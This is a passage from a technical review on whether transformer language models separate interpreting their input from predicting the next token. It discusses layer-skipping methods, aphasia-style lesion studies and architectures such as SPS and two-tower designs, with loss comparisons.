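SPEED's good results at layer 24 do not show that an ordinary Llama model could skip the same layers with the same loss in performance. During fine-tuning, the model could have learned to process prompt tokens more in lower layers, or to have generated tokens collect the information in earlier layers. Llama 3.1 8B had already gone through ordinary pretraining, but fine-tuning on 178,502 examples for two epochs could still have changed the model considerably.

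Patel and colleagues found direct evidence of this adaptation. They compared a model fine-tuned with TokenGate to one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, letting randomly chosen prompt tokens continue past the cut-off in both. The TokenGate model answered questions more accurately regardless of how many tokens continued. Because the tokens were chosen at random, the advantage must come from changes to the model itself. Patel and colleagues suspect that the model learned to spread information across tokens.

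TokenGate also shows that a successful cut-off doesn't mean the model has finished interpreting the prompt. On a test with one fact hidden in about 16,000 tokens, the model answered correctly when only 64 tokens from the document continued past the second of 28 layers. Interpretation has surely not finished by then. The gate mostly found the sentence containing the fact, keeping 21 of its 24 tokens in one example, and those tokens passed through all the remaining layers, as did the question. The test shows that most of the document was irrelevant to the question.

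A low cut-off causes more visible errors when the task depends on more of the text. In one example, the model summarised news articles with 256 of 1,947 tokens continuing to the upper layers. It described the right events but got a person's name, occupation and location wrong. The gate had kept mostly function words and relatively few names.

FastKV and RidgeFill are more informative about ordinary next-token models because neither changes the model's weights. FastKV still runs the fifth of prompt tokens that receive the most attention through every layer, so RidgeFill is the closest to a direct test of whether later tokens need the upper layers' work on the prompt. But RidgeFill replaces that work with a good estimate of it, so its results show that the work is largely predictable and don't establish that later tokens can do without it.

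### Generated tokens need one another

The clearest evidence against a purely predictive upper stage comes from SPEED's model. With the cut-off at layer 24, in the top eight layers a generated token can attend to earlier generated tokens but not to the prompt. Oh and colleagues tested a version in which each generated token attended only to itself and the beginning-of-text marker in those layers. The average score fell from 51.2 to 47.2. Scores fell in all five groups of tasks, including from 46.0 to 40.6 on knowledge questions and from 75.4 to 71.0 on code.

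If the top quarter of the network only converted a finished state into a word, each token would need just its own state in those layers. The drop shows that these layers also use information from other positions. Some of that information could still be used just to predict the next word, which often depends on the exact words before it. But the keys and values in these layers come from states that upper layers have already processed at earlier positions, so some of the upper layers' work probably helps later tokens.

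SPEED may exaggerate this dependence. Its upper layers have no access to the prompt, so they get almost all their context from earlier generated tokens. Fine-tuning could have taught the model to store information in those tokens that an ordinary model would read from the prompt. Cutting the same attention in a model that runs prompt tokens through every layer would show how much of the four-point drop comes from the restriction.

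## Separating the two functions by damage and by design

Neuropsychologists' standard test of whether two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain is the double dissociation. One patient who understands language but can hardly produce it is not enough to show separation, because production may be harder, so that mild damage to a shared system affects it first. A second patient with the reverse pattern makes that explanation much less likely.

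The textbook example is Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) says that people with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but still understand language, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Reading and writing separate more cleanly. Some people can no longer read but can still write (pure alexia), and others can no longer write but can still read (pure agraphia).

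A double dissociation in a language model would require one lesion that harms interpretation but spares prediction, and another that does the reverse. If the stages run in strict order, we should see only the second, because damage to early layers harms both functions. A full double dissociation would therefore be evidence for separate parts that work at least partly in parallel, but its absence would not be evidence against ordered stages.

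Some researchers have borrowed tests designed for aphasia patients. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) perturbs the 2 per cent of components most closely linked to each of the two aphasias and scores the damaged model on a set of clinical tests. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to attention and damage to MLPs cause different symptoms. This is evidence of separate parts, but every layer contains both attention and MLPs, and neither corresponds to interpretation or prediction.

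### Three attempts at the test

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried to run the test directly on models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. A model counts as comprehending an item if it gives the correct written form a higher probability than one competitor, and as producing it if it writes the correct form when it outputs its most probable token at each step.

The first attempt sorted items by whether the model comprehended them, produced them, both or neither. One of these four groups, items produced but not comprehended, is necessarily empty. Suppose again that the possible tokens after "She sat on the river bank and" are "watched" (0.44), "read" (0.33), "ate" (0.15) and "opened" (0.08). If the correct word is "read" and the competitor is "ate", the model comprehends the item but does not produce it, since it would write "watched". The model cannot produce an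 item without comprehending it, because the token it writes is more probable than every other token, including the competitor, so no lesion could destroy comprehension and leave production intact.

Forms with several tokens could avoid this problem, but a fair comparison also requires the correct form and its competitor to have the same number of tokens. Only one of 50 items built for this purpose met both conditions in the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Pythia.

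For the second attempt, Saldaña Ulloa removed one attention head, one layer's attention or one layer's MLP at a time, and used graded scores:

comprehension = a − b

production = a − c

Here a is the average log-probability of the correct form, b is that of the competitor, and c is that of the model's most probable token. The production score is zero if the model would write the correct form and negative otherwise.

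Comparing how much a lesion harms each ability requires a common scale, but the damage was too uneven to provide one. In GPT-2, the largest production damage was more than a hundred times the median. Three indices of selective damage mostly measured how badly the lesion had broken the model overall, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 in absolute value. Replacing the damage with ranks solved this problem, but a difference in ranks cannot exceed 1, and random reshuffling produced values up to 0.96, so a real effect would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

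In the third attempt, the two kinds of damage were positively correlated across lesions of similar overall severity in all three models tested, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. These correlations do not establish that the two abilities share parts, because both scores contain a. If a lesion lowers a by 0.5 and leaves b and c unchanged, both scores fall by 0.5, whichever ability the lesion affects.

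Changes in a alone explained 96 per cent of the variance in production damage and 57 per cent in comprehension damage. The second figure is presumably lower because lesions also shift the competitor's probability a good deal. When Saldaña Ulloa removed the effect of a from both scores, the correlation between them fell to 0.13, barely distinguishable from chance, and a second correction left no detectable correlation. Saldaña Ulloa therefore withdrew the study's original claim that comprehension and production fail together.

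### Why an encoder and a decoder are no substitute

Using an encoder–decoder model such as T5, which already has two stacks, could avoid scores based on the output. If the two stacks represent the same text very differently, reading and writing might seem to be separate.

Saldaña Ulloa gives three reasons why it does not. First, the architecture largely determines the answer in advance, since two separate stacks will differ, while a single stack cannot differ from itself. Second, the measure hardly responds to language. Shuffling the tokens within each sentence changed the difference between the stacks by only 0.02 on average across four models, and in two of them the shuffled text gave a larger difference. Third, the estimates depended on the test sentences. The difference shrank by about a third in two of the four models when hundreds of varied sentences replaced a few repeated patterns.

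The study also compared the two ends of the network, the embedding and the unembedding. GPT-2 and OPT use one matrix for both, while Pythia learns a separate matrix for each. The two matrices in the Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Pythia 160M, one of the measures behind this scale rose from 0.015 to 0.494 early in training and then fell to 0.210, mostly because the unembedding kept changing. The input and output formats therefore became partly distinct, but the comparison does not show at which layer one replaces the other.

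Saldaña Ulloa cautions that the failure of these operations to separate the two functions does not show that the functions are identical inside the model. The tests had difficulty separating them because they measured both abilities from the same next-token distribution. A probe on a middle layer avoids this problem because its score does not include the probability of the next token. In Parley's work with artificial grammars, removing the upper layers made prediction worse, but a probe could still read the abstract symbols, which is half of a dissociation.

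The same study found another one-way dissociation in Pythia 160M. Removing a single attention head harmed how well the model copied from its context but not how well it distinguished real words from impossible letter strings. It is thus easier to find separate parts for particular abilities than for interpretation and prediction as a whole.

### Two slots for every token

Saldaña Ulloa suggests training a model with deliberately separate pathways as a next experiment. Monea and colleagues had already built a similar model to test their hypothesis that the two functions of a hidden state compete.

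The State-Prediction Separation (SPS) transformer inserts a learned placeholder after every token. In "river bank and", the model processes "bank" in one slot, which stores keys and values but makes no prediction, and predicts "and" in the placeholder's slot. All later positions can attend to the slot for "bank", but only those within the next 64 tokens can attend to its placeholder. Both slots pass through the same weights, so interpretation and prediction use different vectors, but both happen at every layer.

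The extra slots increase computation per token by a factor of 1.72 to 1.97 in the models of Monea and colleagues, and 1.6 to 1.95 in those that Kim later trained. Some of the benefit could come from this extra computation. The most useful control, called Delayed State, also has placeholders and costs the same, but its lasting record comes from the placeholders, so the same vector has to both store and predict. All models in the table trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text:

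| Parameters | Loss, ordinary | Loss, Delayed State | Loss, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The advantage of SPS over the ordinary model grows with size, from 0.042 to 0.068 nats, as Monea and colleagues emphasise, but its advantage over Delayed State stays at about 0.02 nats at every size. The growth comes from the extra computation that SPS and Delayed State share. So the competition between the two jobs seems real but small, and does not increase over this range of sizes. The 0.02 may slightly overestimate this competition, because Delayed State has to form its lasting record in a slot that starts from a placeholder instead of the token itself.

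Another control kept both slots available for the whole text, so later positions could read everything they can read in SPS and more. At 1.68 billion parameters, its loss was 2.411, which is worse than that of SPS. Lasting access to the prediction slots therefore raised the loss, probably because training then pushed the model to store context in those slots as well.

Whether SPS is worth the extra computation depends on the size of the training run. Monea and colleagues found that for runs of less than about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a larger ordinary model was the better use of the same computation.

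Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026) took the separation further in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*. Their prediction stream writes no keys or values, so nothing it computes at one position can reach a later one. In a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.896 to 2.867. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) also reports lower loss from a separate prediction branch that never writes to the cache. A next-token model therefore doesn't need to pass prediction-specific work to later tokens.

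Langford and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer first and added the prediction stream later. Adding it after 42.5 per cent of training gave 94 per cent of the full gain, and adding it after 75 per cent gave 71 per cent. Most of the benefit appeared within about 15 billion tokens, so the ordinary model's weights must already have been fairly well suited to both jobs. Another version, in which the two streams shared a single MLP computation at each position, kept most of the gain, so separate MLP computations do not seem necessary.

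With total computation held equal, the gain almost disappeared. The model that had two streams throughout training was 0.006 nats worse than an ordinary model trained on more tokens, and the models that switched to two streams late in training were 0.005 to 0.009 nats better.

### Two towers

The two streams of SPS share their weights, which makes it hard to tell what each one computes. Kim's models avoid this problem because each tower has its own weights. In the Two-tower model, each predicting layer reads from the storing layer at the same depth, while in the Sequential model, every predicting layer reads only from the last storing layer.

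Linear probes show how far the functions had separated by the last layer of each stream. The table gives probe errors in nats for models with 12 layers per stream:

| Stream | Error for the previous token | Error for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| SPS, state | 2.70 | 5.35 |
| SPS, prediction | 4.29 | 3.61 |
| Two-tower, state | 2.93 | 4.8–5.1 |
| Two-tower, prediction | 4.35 | 3.52 |
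| Sequential, state | 2.03 | 4.8–5.1 |
| Sequential, prediction | 4.45 | 3.51 |

Guessing the next token from the current token alone (the bigram baseline) gives an error of 5.24. The state streams' error stays close to this even after 12 layers, so they never become good next-token predictors, but the previous token remains readable from them up to the top layer. Representing the text therefore doesn't require steadily improving the next-token guess, contrary to a strict version of iterative refinement. However, the previous token is a very simple property, and Kim did not probe for word sense or grammar.

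Information about the previous token drops abruptly in the last two layers of the ordinary transformer but gradually in the prediction streams. In the Sequential model, the error for the previous token rises from 3.44 at the fourth predicting layer to 4.45 at the twelfth, as next-token prediction improves.

The state and prediction towers also handle different steps of copying from context. Suppose "river bank" appears early in a text and "river" appears again later. To predict "bank" by copying, an attention head must first record, at "bank", that the previous token was "river". At the second "river", another head can then find that record and copy "bank". The heads that attended most strongly to the previous token were in the state towers, and most of the heads that did the matching were in the prediction towers.

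Kim tested this by removing the three state heads that attended most to the previous token. The loss on tokens the model could copy rose by 0.095 to 0.202 nats, compared with 0.007 to 0.020 when control heads were removed. The parts were separate, but not strictly, because the state heads also did some matching. When both towers shared one set of weights, restoring a single head had almost no effect, so this evidence does not show that an ordinary transformer uses equally separate parts.

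### Which design predicts best

Kim trained four designs at four sizes, each on 20 billion tokens. At each size, the ordinary, Two-tower and Sequential models have the same number of parameters (excluding the token tables) and use the same computation per token, so the towers are half as deep as the ordinary model. SPS uses 1.6 to 1.9 times as much computation.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Two-tower | Sequential | SPS |
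|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 million | 3.306 | 3.301 | 3.232 | 3.250 |
| 27.3 million | 3.113 | 3.095 | 3.034 | 3.045 |
| 92 million | 2.865 | 2.838 | 2.801 | 2.797 |
| 327 million | 2.653 | 2.639 | 2.611 | 2.583 |

When trained on the same number of tokens, Sequential was the best design at the two smallest sizes, tied with SPS at 92 million parameters, and did worse than SPS at 327 million. When given the same total computation, Sequential could train on nearly twice as many tokens as SPS and did better at both larger sizes, with 2.760 against 2.797 at 92 million parameters and 2.557 against 2.583 at 327 million.

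The comparison between Two-tower and Sequential tests the effect of order most directly. The two models have the same parts and use the same compute, differing only in whether the storing tower finishes before prediction starts. Finishing it first lowered the loss at every size, by 0.028 to 0.069 nats. The loss fell for all kinds of token, not only those the model could copy.

Dividing the 12 layers equally gave the lowest loss. Six layers for storing and six for predicting gave 2.801, compared with 2.813 for three and nine and 2.815 for nine and three. But eight and four gave 2.804, which is too close to 2.801 to show which division is better, so the best boundary is not sharply defined.

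Prediction also benefits from access to the earlier storing layers' outputs. In another version, each predicting layer learned its own mixture of all the storing layers' outputs, which lowered the loss by another 0.005 to 0.014 nats. The final storing layer's output was the largest single source for every predicting layer, but the later predicting layers took about a third of their input from the first nine of the 12 storing layers. The best arrangement is therefore mostly sequential, with some access to unfinished interpretation.

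### Older splits

The first transformer, from 2017, was divided into an encoder and a decoder. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) compared modern versions of this design with ordinary next-token models at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary models used computation more efficiently in pretraining, while the encoder–decoder models did as well or better after training to follow instructions. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of separation itself, because the encoder can also read its text in both directions and the decoder still has to interpret what it has written so far.

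*You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduces YOCO, a design for saving memory that more closely resembles the Sequential model. Its lower half produces a single set of keys and values that every layer in the upper half uses. Later tokens never use the upper half's computations on earlier tokens, so prompt tokens can skip the upper half without changing the output. In ordinary models, methods that let prompt tokens skip layers are only approximate. Sun and colleagues report that YOCO compares favourably with an ordinary transformer as model size and training data grow.

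Kim built intermediate designs between the ordinary transformer and Sequential, with 12 layers and roughly 92 million parameters:

| Design | Upper six layers start from | Upper six layers attend to | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State after layer 6 | States from the layer below | 2.865 |
| YOCO-style | State after layer 6 | One shared set of keys and values from layer 6 | 2.850 |
| Continued stream | State after layer 6 | Layer 6 states, with separate keys and values per layer | 2.826 |
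| Sequential | A new embedding of the current token | Layer 6 states, with separate keys and values per layer | 2.801 |

The continued stream is nearly an ordinary transformer. The main difference is that its upper layers read each token's state as it was after layer 6, without the changes later layers make. This reduced the loss by 0.039 nats without extra compute. At this size, a next-token model does better if its upper layers never change the states that other positions read.

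That result also helps explain why Oh and colleagues' SPEED model performed worse when generated tokens could not attend to one another in its top layers. The model may have needed information from those positions without needing the top layers to process them.

Starting prediction from a new vector lowered the loss by a further 0.025 nats, which is another estimate of how much keeping both jobs in one vector raises the loss. However, the two jobs also help each other. When Kim blocked the training signal from passing directly from the upper half of the continued stream into the lower half, so that it could arrive only through the keys and values, the loss rose from 2.826 to 2.846. If the signal from prediction only interfered with storing context, blocking it should have lowered the loss. Each design in this comparison had only one training run, except for the ordinary and Sequential models.

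### What the gains imply about ordinary models

If ordinary transformers already kept interpretation and prediction fully separate, designing a model to separate them should bring little benefit. The gains suggest that they do not, and that using one vector for both makes predictions somewhat worse. The effect is modest, since the difference between SPS and Delayed State, a reduction of 0.02 nats in loss, means that the model gives the correct token about 2 per cent more probability on average. This agrees with the earlier finding that much of what a model computes for the present prediction is also useful for later ones.

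The gains do not show that ordinary training produces the same two stages as Sequential, because the architecture makes such a separation difficult. If the upper half of the network turned every state entirely into a prediction, the upper layers at later positions could read only predictions from earlier positions. It is therefore useful for the model to keep a record of the text in the same vector as the developing prediction until few layers remain that could read it.

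This would explain why the ordinary model in Kim's experiments loses information about the previous token only in its last two layers, although it starts forming its prediction earlier. It would also mean that the layer where a model loses information about its input is a poor guide to where prediction begins. A model can work on its prediction over many layers while still storing the input, and then only predict in a very short final stage.

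It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. Sequential's advantage in loss over the ordinary transformer fell from 0.079 nats at 27 million parameters to 0.042 at 327 million. Kim attributes about two-thirds of the decline between the two largest sizes to splitting the layers between two towers and to reading only one state level. Lower loss also did not always bring better use of distant text. After further training on long documents, the 92-million-parameter Sequential model found a number hidden in 32,000 tokens of text 15 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for the ordinary transformer.
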